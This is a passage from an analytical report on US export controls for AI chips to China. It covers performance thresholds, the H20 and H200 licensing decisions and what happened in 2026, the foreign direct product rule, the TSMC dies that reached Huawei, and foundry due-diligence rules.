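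BIS also closed a smaller gap in the definitions that would have let a designer get under the memory bandwidth limit by moving memory to another part of the system. Any bandwidth between a chip and its memory must count as memory bandwidth, wherever the memory sits, unless the seller counts it as interconnect bandwidth.

### Arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth

McGuire argues that training a model needs both high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while for inference (running a finished model) memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP.

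By a rough calculation, an H20 generates text for a single user about a fifth faster than an H100, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of one) for one user, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. An H20 can read the model 57 times a second, and an H100 can read it 48 times. The H20 can do enough arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens a second, so memory speed limits its output.

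Companies usually serve many users at once, because a single read of the model can then produce a token for each of them. Each added user requires more arithmetic but no more time to read the model. On these figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users and is more than six times as fast with several hundred. Long conversations favour the H20 more, because the chip also has to read stored data about each one. Training resembles the case with hundreds of users, since the chip processes large batches of text together. The crossover point is approximate because real chips don't reach their rated peaks.

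A limit on arithmetic speed alone therefore lets through good inference chips, as happened with the H20. A limit on memory bandwidth alone would let through chips with very fast arithmetic and modest memory bandwidth, and it would also catch more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, compared with 1,555 GB/s for the first A100, so a limit low enough to stop that A100 would stop the gaming card too.

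The two measures can rank chips differently. McGuire notes that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a China-specific version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip that President Trump declined to let the company sell. Using both measures is probably best, but it means more products need checking.

Another weakness of TPP is that it doesn't reflect the speed a chip gains by working with shorter numbers. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, but the formula cancels this out. A chip with the same 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode would have the same TPP, but it could be half as fast at running a model that uses 8-bit numbers. McGuire says Huawei's best chips lack support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a comparison based on TPP probably overstates their performance.

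### Counting transistors instead

A foundry often can't check a chip's TPP figure, because it knows more about the chip's layout than about how the customer will use it. TSMC made nearly three million AI chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the rules, according to McGuire. BIS now tells foundries to presume that a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

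One way to overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted is to count its transistors. The foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. A finished package with fewer than 30 billion transistors can qualify as unrestricted, provided the foundry or an approved company packages it. The H100, by comparison, has 80 billion transistors. At the density of TSMC's N3P process, 30 billion transistors take up about 134 square millimetres.

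This is a crude substitute for TPP because it counts every transistor, whatever the transistor does. A large chip for a car or a network switch could exceed the limit without being much use for AI. How much harm these false alarms do depends on how easily designers can prove that their products are harmless. In November 2026, BIS made this harder for designers in countries that face licence requirements, as Morrison Foerster explain. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers soon afterwards, threatening the supply of smartphone, television and car chips (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

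### A fixed limit or a moving one

The 4,800 limit has not changed since 2022, when it was about 30% of an H100's TPP. The average AI chip that Nvidia ships in 2026 is worth about four H100s, so the same limit would be roughly 8% of its TPP. A fixed limit therefore gets stricter relative to the best chips every year without BIS doing anything, which suits a government that wants to slow a rival down.

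But ordinary products also improve, so more gaming cards and workstations will pass 4,800 TPP, and BIS will spend more of its time on goods with little military value. Chinese designers can pass the limit too. McGuire puts the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 80% of the H200's, or about 12,700. Denying China a 5,000-TPP chip no longer keeps that level of performance out of the country, although it still reduces the number of chips China has.

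BIS has changed performance limits before. For years it controlled exports of high-performance computers by their speed, under lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and on goods with military uses. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the measure and set new limits, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) reflected a later increase. Those changes followed international agreement, whereas BIS can change its AI chip limits alone, which is faster but gives allies less say.

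The transistor limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory is set to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The schedule lets companies plan, but BIS had to guess years ahead how quickly transistor counts in ordinary chips would grow. The text it printed in February 2025 gives no higher limit for 2028, presumably by mistake.

A limit could instead track the best American chip, such as by staying at a tenth of its TPP. That would keep the ratio between the two countries' chips fixed, but the chips China could import would improve as fast as Nvidia's. Or it could track the best Chinese chip, on the argument that withholding what China can make achieves little. The limit would then depend heavily on how officials measure that chip. It might be 12,700 based on the paper specifications of Huawei's 910C, or 9,500 based on its measured performance, which DeepSeek's researchers found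 to be 60% of an H100's. Huawei planned a lower TPP for its 2026 chips than for the 910C, so a strict version of the rule would have had to lower the limit.

In January 2026 BIS set a second, much higher threshold, at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Chips at or above either figure still face a presumption of denial for China, while those below both can get case-by-case review. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify for review. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the threshold to fit existing products. The threshold is well above the performance of Huawei's chips, which according to McGuire aren't planned to surpass the H200 until the end of 2027.

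### A limit per chip or on the total

A limit per chip is easy to check because each product either exceeds it or doesn't, but it doesn't limit how much total computing power a country can buy. About 670,000 H20s have the same combined TPP as 100,000 H100s. A buyer would pay more for electricity, buildings and networking, and would lose some performance by connecting so many chips, but might accept that if there were no better option. The performance loss is smaller for inference, because separate groups of chips can serve different users.

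A limit on the total, such as the January 2026 rule's cap on sales to China, deals with this directly. McGuire, who wrote before the rule came out, considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. The cap would allow this only if American customers had received six million.

They almost certainly had not by the start of that year. According to statements McGuire cites, Nvidia made four to five million AI chips in 2025, about double its 2024 output, and a fifth of the 2025 chips belonged to the H200's generation. Even if that fifth and all of Nvidia's 2024 output had been H200s sold in America, the allowance would have been about 1.6 million chips. Those chips would still have nearly twice the computing power of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

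This cap is weak because it follows American sales instead of any judgement about how much computing power is safe for China to have. It counts sales from launch, so an older chip that sold well in America keeps a large allowance after American customers have moved on to better chips. A fixed total would avoid that, but BIS would have to choose a number, divide it among competing exporters and revise it as chips improve. Any total also depends on an accurate count, and smuggled chips don't appear in exporters' records. BIS uses a fixed total for rented computing power. A data centre can supply Chinese customers with up to 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, before the new licence requirement applies.

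## Deciding whether to license sales of older chips

A chip that exceeds BIS's performance limits can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. In 2025 and 2026 the US government twice began licensing a chip it had blocked, first the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Both times the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence. By August the government was willing to grant licences in exchange for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, an arrangement that President Trump confirmed, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company could sell as much as $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded, but she left the chip out of the official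 forecast (Fortune, 2025).

Her caution was justified, because China refused to let H20s in. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He argued that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would help them.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, and BIS's rule followed on 15 January 2026. The rule's case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the US first, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import tariff may also be easier to defend legally than the 15% share, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

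### What an exporter has to show

To get case-by-case review under the rule, an exporter has to satisfy BIS on these points:

- Performance: the chip is below the rule's limits and was on sale in the United States by January 2026.
- Volume: shipments to China and Macau stay within the cap of 50% of the product's American sales, measured in total TPP.
- Supply: the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
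- End use: the chips will not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no barred organisation will get remote access to them.
- Customer screening: the buyer describes how it checks its own customers, and the exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other countries.
- Model weights: a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
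- Physical security: the exporter describes how the buyer protects the chips.
- Testing: an independent American laboratory tests samples of each shipment before export.

Even if an exporter meets every condition, BIS reviews the application and can still refuse it. The buyer can't easily resell the chips, because transfers within China remain under a presumption of denial.

BIS can check the conditions on volume and testing inside the United States. Customer screening and the limits on model weights depend on what happens in Chinese data centres, so BIS has to rely heavily on what the buyer reports. The condition on weights also fits badly with how Chinese developers work. Alibaba, one of the approved buyers, rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If read literally, the rule would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of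 a model trained on licensed H200s.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's simplest argument for licensed sales is that they bring in money. Kress said in 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", and Nvidia can spend some of what it earns on developing its next chips. McGuire says China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The same share today would be $23 billion to $29 billion a quarter.

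But Nvidia's research doesn't seem to be short of money. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same period. The company is short of parts, and in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 financial year. She also said that H200 sales to China lowered Nvidia's profit margin, so an H200 built for China may earn Nvidia less than another chip made from the same scarce parts and sold elsewhere. The revenue argument is stronger for H200s already in stock.

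The other main argument is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, long complained that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives, according to Fortune. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

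This argument rests largely on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI models on Nvidia's chips. A company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retune its code, retrain its engineers and use less mature tools. If Nvidia keeps selling, fewer companies will switch. Huawei then has less revenue to spend on new chips and fewer users to find faults in its software, and Washington can still cut off supply later. The Trump administration seems to have accepted at least part of this argument. According to McGuire, concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor was one reason for the H200 decision.

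McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. This is a good answer on Huawei's revenue but a weaker one on software, because an engineer whose employer has plenty of H200s has little reason to learn Huawei's tools, even if Huawei sells every chip it makes.

Keeping China dependent on American chips would also require selling it a lot of them. A few thousand wouldn't keep China's programmers on CUDA, and enough H200s to do so would add greatly to the country's computing power. Chinese buyers had also learned from the H20 letter that Washington could cut them off, as chip designers had learned from the design-software ban.

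### How much computing power the sales could add

McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, the chips would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. To avoid exaggerating the effect, he assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his central estimate.

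McGuire's conclusion also holds using Epoch AI's figures. Four million of Huawei's 2026 chips would equal about 2.3 million H100s, well below the roughly three million from the H200s. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the H200s equally, each would get 750,000. The largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000.

The weak point is the three million figure, which is far more than the 50% cap allows. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated from past sales that the cap would permit between 787,000 and one million H200s. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), even that many would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026, making China's new supply five times as large as it would be without the sales. If Epoch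 AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output is correct, the sales would only roughly double that supply.

### Whether the sales take chips from American buyers

Exporters have to certify that their sales to China won't reduce the number of chips available to American customers, but BIS's rule gives no method for checking this. IFP proposed a method that treats existing stock and new production separately.

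Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. IFP found only weak evidence that selling them to China would deprive American buyers. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved on to Blackwell. But the typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so people still wanted to use them.

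Whether a sale to China diverts chips from American buyers also depends on the price. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered H200s at around $27,000 each, when online prices in the US were about $30,000 to $34,000. The Institute for Progress would count a sale as diversion if even one American customer wanted the chip at the Chinese price and couldn't get it. Large American buyers negotiate private discounts, so the Bureau of Industry and Security would need to see Nvidia's order books to find out whether there was such a customer.

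The evidence on new production was much stronger. Suppliers of logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging were all short of capacity in 2026. IFP estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s, because an H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same type. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gained.

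That calculation assumes that memory limits production and that memory makers can't increase their output. But Nvidia's behaviour supports the general point that making H200s takes capacity from newer chips. It made about 250,000 more H200s in early 2026, then reportedly halted production in March while it waited for Beijing's approval and gave the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. If IFP is right, a strict reading of BIS's supply condition would let Nvidia sell China the H200s it has already made but not build new ones for it.

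### What happened in 2026

BIS was willing to approve sales. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to work faster on H200 applications, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May, the US had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the licences for ByteDance and Tencent were understood to cover up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

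The licences led to few deliveries. On Nvidia's first-quarter earnings call, Kress said the company had yet to earn any revenue from them and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country" (quoted in CEOInterviews, *Colette Kress on China export controls*). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though more buyers had licences by then.

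The Chinese government was rationing imports. In July, officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were awaiting shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

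Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on these reports. Sales of H200s for China made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Licensed sales of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or 2.2% of data-centre revenue. At $27,000 a chip, sales over the two quarters amount to at most about 120,000 H200s.

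| H200s for China | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | McGuire |
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | Over 2 million | IFP |
| Maximum under the 50% cap | 787,000 to 1 million | IFP |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Imports Beijing might approve, as of July | Under 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| Sold by October, judging by revenue | Up to about 120,000 | NVIDIA, AsiaOne |

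The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales. At the reported price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, several times that revenue. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of those chips as sold, or the two unnamed sources gave a number that was too high.

On 17 November 2026 Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Beijing's import limits are an obvious possibility, but Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links closer scrutiny of the company's China sales to reports of his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics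 are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Huang had earlier said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. For licensed H200s this was true until spring 2026, and it may become true again. His figure excludes smuggled chips and weaker products that US rules allow. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than ten times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200s.

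McGuire warned about sales on a scale that never took place, so the events of 2026 don't test his warning. They do seem to count against his reading of Beijing's motives. If China had refused the H20 only to get a better chip, it should have welcomed the H200, but it kept rationing H200s while the unofficial price of an eight-chip server tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell, but a wish to protect demand for Chinese chips explains its behaviour more simply, particularly its instructions about inference.

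The dependence argument also held up poorly. Chinese companies clearly wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government limited how far they could rely on them. Huang's supporters could fairly say that years of American controls had caused Beijing's distrust, and nobody can show what Beijing would have done without those controls. But Beijing stayed cautious after Washington relaxed its rule, so offering licences at this stage seems to create little dependence.

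IFP's concern about new production looks well founded. Nvidia's original stock of 700,000 H200s was several times what it later sold to China, so it didn't need the 250,000 it added in early 2026. By IFP's ratio, making those chips could have delayed about 190,000 B200s for American buyers while adding little or nothing to China's computing power. BIS could reduce the risk of this happening again by asking exporters for proof of Chinese import approval before they build chips to fill an order.

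## Applying US law to chips made abroad

When TSMC ships an AI chip from Taiwan to a buyer in Singapore, the chip never enters the United States, and neither company is American. The US government still claims authority over the sale. Its export rules apply to goods in the United States, to American goods anywhere, and to foreign-made goods that contain enough American parts or, far more important for chips, are made with American technology.

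### American parts: the de minimis rule

The de minimis rule exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. The seller divides the value of the controlled American parts by the value of the finished product. US rules apply if the result is above 25% for most destinations, including China, or above 10% for Iran, North Korea and a few others.

Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, the seller counts only the American parts that would need a licence, or a licence exception, to go to the product's final destination, and adds up their fair market value. If a Malaysian firm builds a $10,000 device with $2,000 of such parts, or 20%, the device is outside US jurisdiction if it goes to China but inside it if it goes to Iran. Some goods have no minimum. Under BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, a single controlled American chip can be enough to bring certain powerful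 computers under US jurisdiction.

The de minimis rule counts only what is physically in the product. A chip made by TSMC may have passed through dozens of American machines, but it contains almost nothing American, so the rule rarely applies to it.

### American technology: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules that apply US law to some chips made abroad. Each rule in BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) specifies an American input, a foreign-made product, and a destination or user, and it applies only when all three match.

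The input can be American technology or software used directly to make the product, such as a chip design program. It can also be the plant that made the chip, if a "major component" of that plant is itself a product of specified American technology. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, wherever it was built. One essential etching machine from Applied Materials is therefore enough, even if the company assembled it in Singapore, and every advanced foundry has such machines.

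The product and the destination or user vary from rule to rule. These are the main rules for AI chips:

| Rule | Foreign-made product | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | Any item | Other listed organisations, including Chinese AI chip designers |
| Advanced computing | AI chips and computers containing them | Anywhere in the world |
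| Supercomputer | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau |

In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the advanced computing rule to "any location worldwide". BIS kept that extension when it withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster point out. The advanced computing rule also covers some designs. If a Chinese company uses American software to develop the production files for a restricted chip, those files are subject to US law.

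The foreign direct product rule establishes only that BIS has authority over a sale. The exporter then has to check the chip, the destination and the buyer, as for any other export, to determine whether the sale needs a licence. An H200 sold to a German company, for example, is subject to US rules but needs no licence.

### How the rule cut Huawei off from TSMC

The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to Huawei, but TSMC did not, because the chips it made for Huawei in Taiwan had too little American content to exceed the de minimis limit. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple. For a year, the listing hurt American firms that sold to Huawei but did not stop Huawei from getting advanced chips.

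In May 2020 BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule specifically for Huawei, covering chips that foundries made from Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy a finished phone processor from another designer, such as MediaTek of Taiwan, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost any chip Huawei might buy.

PocketLaw's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* reproduces a 2022 version of the text, which can be applied to a Huawei order at TSMC as follows:

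1. Input: TSMC's factory contains essential equipment made with the American technology listed in the rule.
2. Product: the rule covers any item, including a wafer, "whether finished or unfinished". TSMC can't avoid it by shipping half-processed wafers for another factory to complete.
3. User: TSMC knows that Huawei is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user, or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes or orders.
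4. Licence: Huawei's entry on the Entity List says that TSMC needs one.

The chip's performance doesn't matter at any step, so a simple controller for a Huawei phone needs a licence just as a fast AI processor does.

TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Huawei did not release another phone with a new high-end processor of its own until August 2023, using a chip made by SMIC. The rule therefore delayed Huawei's high-end phone processors by about three years, but it also gave SMIC a large and determined customer.

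In 2022 BIS extended the Entity List rule to Chinese organisations in advanced computing, "deploying the playbook initially constructed for Huawei", according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In October 2023 it added 13 Chinese organisations developing advanced chips.

The third step is the weak point because it depends on what the seller knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a foundry can't protect itself by not asking questions. But a foundry that asks and is told a plausible lie may still ship the chips.

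### Control by headquarters

Until late 2023, a Chinese company could often buy restricted chips through a subsidiary in a country that BIS hadn't restricted. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. An exporter therefore has to identify the ultimate parent of a buyer in Malaysia or Ireland.

The headquarters requirement nearly disappeared by accident for the more powerful category of chips, 3A090.a. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for these chips, and BIS moved their headquarters requirement into it. BIS left the headquarters requirement for the less powerful category, 3A090.b, where it was. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the headquarters requirement still applied to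 the more powerful chips. If it did not, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for weaker chips but not for H100s.

BIS settled the question a year later, in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. It said the requirement still applied to both categories because it predated the Diffusion Rule. "Bona fide" data centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

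The move also made the requirement stricter. The 2023 version applied only if the exporter knew about the buyer's headquarters. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the version for 3A090.a chips has no such condition. BIS can therefore penalise an exporter that honestly failed to discover a Chinese parent. This gives exporters a strong reason to investigate, but a careful exporter can still be punished for a buyer's fraud.

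A headquarters test still misses companies that Chinese investors influence without being the ultimate parent, and it depends on accurate ownership records in the buyer's country. In its November 2026 rule, BIS told exporters, foundries and data centres to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in D:5 countries or Macau. The rule also addressed Chinese companies renting chips from non-Chinese owners, which the headquarters test never covered.

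### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) later estimated the leak at more than 2.9 million dies. Huawei could use one of these dies in a 910B or two in its more powerful chip, the 910C. It kept a stockpile, which the paper calls a "die bank", and drew on it while SMIC was struggling to produce enough dies of its own.

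By their estimate, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would need roughly 2 million to 2.2 million dies. The TSMC dies could have been more than enough for all of them, although Huawei also used some from SMIC. China's leading AI chip therefore depended largely on TSMC for two years, even though US law was supposed to stop the foundry from making chips for Huawei.

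The leak from this one foundry may have given China more computing power than all the chips smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, provided that Huawei could find enough memory to go with the dies. Pairing all 2.9 million dies would give Huawei 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. Those chips would equal about 1.2 million H100s by their specifications, or about 870,000 by the performance that DeepSeek measured. Epoch AI's median estimate for the smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

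The law already covered the dies in Huawei's 910C. Each of the chip's two dies has a total processing performance of about 6,350 and, at 665 square millimetres, a performance density of about 9.5, both above BIS's limits for the top category. TSMC needed a licence to send such a die to any customer in China, even one with no connection to Huawei. The failure was in checking the chip's performance, which a foundry can't easily do.

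BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 by warning them that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. This warning did not suit the Huawei dies well, because a bare die has no memory until someone else adds it.

In November 2024, BIS reportedly ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025, it added 16 organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List (14 under China and two under Singapore) and issued new rules for foundries. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

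The dies Huawei already had could not be recalled, but Patel and colleagues expected it to run out of them by about mid-2026. They also believed shell companies were still ordering from TSMC on Huawei's behalf, both for the switches that connect its AI chips and for a general-purpose data-centre processor made on TSMC's more advanced 5-nanometre node. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the Ascend dies. If they are right, TSMC products were still helping Huawei build AI systems after the scandal, and no AI chip threshold would cover those products.

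### The foundry due diligence rule

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by making foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that BIS was concerned that designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and intended use.

BIS gave several reasons why its earlier guidance had failed. Some chips exceed the performance limits with fewer than 50 billion transistors, so the guidance's warning sign did not cover them. A customer could order dies just below the limit from a foundry and have another company combine them into a restricted chip. Some contracts also forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file. BIS therefore based the new rule on the process node and the number of transistors, which the foundry can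 check itself or with the packager.

A foundry could overcome the presumption if it or an approved packaging company confirmed the chip's transistor count. It could also do so by working for a trusted designer, meaning a company that BIS had approved or that qualified as "authorised".

The first list of approved designers had 33 names. Most were American, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, but MediaTek, Sony and Nokia were also on it. BIS also named 24 approved packaging companies. It left out China's JCET, because no company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau can qualify for either list. BIS reasoned that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

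Authorised status was meant as a temporary route for other designers based in Taiwan or in countries that cooperate with the US on export controls. They had to answer questions about their business and owners, and the foundry had to report their orders to BIS every quarter. The form also covers suspicious details, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, since 13 April 2026 a designer has had to apply for full approval to be authorised, and its temporary status ends 180 days after it applies.

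This rule would very probably have covered the Huawei dies. At the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre node, a die of 665 square millimetres has about 60 billion transistors, twice the 30 billion limit. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an approved or authorised designer. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence whatever Sophgo said about the chip's speed.

A transistor count works less well against a company that splits a design across several chips. A Chinese company could set up a designer in Southeast Asia, order chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each and link many of them together. BIS's November 2026 rule targets this route, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report from South Korea's *Electronic Times*. A count from the foundry or packager is no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in country groups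 D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore and Malaysia, that the rule placed under a chip licence requirement.

These designers can overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorised. A Singaporean company can apply for approval, but a Chinese company can't, so it has no way to overcome the presumption. A foundry therefore needs a licence to make it any logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, even a small phone processor. This is why TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers.

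As a side effect, the change may help Washington by limiting how many AI chips SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues noted that Xiaomi and Oppo, two Chinese phone makers, had their processors made at TSMC, which left SMIC free to make more AI chips. If TSMC turns such companies away, they will compete with Huawei for SMIC's advanced capacity. The effect could be small, since Patel and colleagues thought SMIC had spare capacity and that Huawei's real shortage was memory.

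The burden falls partly on companies that have done nothing wrong. 이 reports that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the two transistor counts, and that South Korea's chip industry fears losing their orders. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung. A small Malaysian designer of car chips now has to persuade an American committee that it is trustworthy before a Korean foundry can make its product without a licence.

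The November rule also makes BIS more dependent on knowing who a designer really is. A foundry can't tell who owns a design company by measuring its die, so a front company in Taiwan or Japan that hides its Chinese backers well could still pass as an ordinary local designer.

### The objection from sovereignty

Governments normally claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own citizens and companies. A sale by a Taiwanese factory to a Singaporean buyer involves neither American territory nor an American company. Critics see the foreign direct product rule as an intrusion because it lets officials in Washington forbid a sale that the seller's and buyer's own governments both allow. The rule on design files goes further by covering a Chinese company's own work because of the software it used.

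Objections to applying US law abroad are much older than AI. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies that were using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and several governments told their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months.

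The US government replies that its authority comes from the American technology used to make the chips, not from any claim to govern Taiwan or Singapore. BIS wrote in 2025 that many of the chips it restricted in 2022 either originated in the United States or came from American "technology, software, or tools". On this view, a foundry can avoid American rules by giving up American tools. That choice is largely theoretical, since making advanced chips, as BIS wrote in the same document, "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools".

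A more practical reply is that controls don't work without this reach. Huawei's 2019 listing barely affected the company's supply of advanced chips until BIS extended US law to TSMC's factories.

Washington also backs its claim with threats. In the November 2026 rule, BIS said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It also threatened to add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

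The legal argument probably matters less than TSMC's dependence on American machines, spare parts and software, without which it can't run its factories. European governments ordered companies to defy US rules in 1982, but Taiwan's government has not done so with TSMC. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list, which gives TSMC a domestic reason to refuse them. When a government disagrees more strongly, as the Dutch government has at times over ASML's older machines, Washington has usually preferred to negotiate.

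Other governments can copy the rule. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, or made with its rare-earth technology. American officials denounced this as a power grab, and China suspended it within weeks as part of a trade truce.

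## Restricting chipmaking machines

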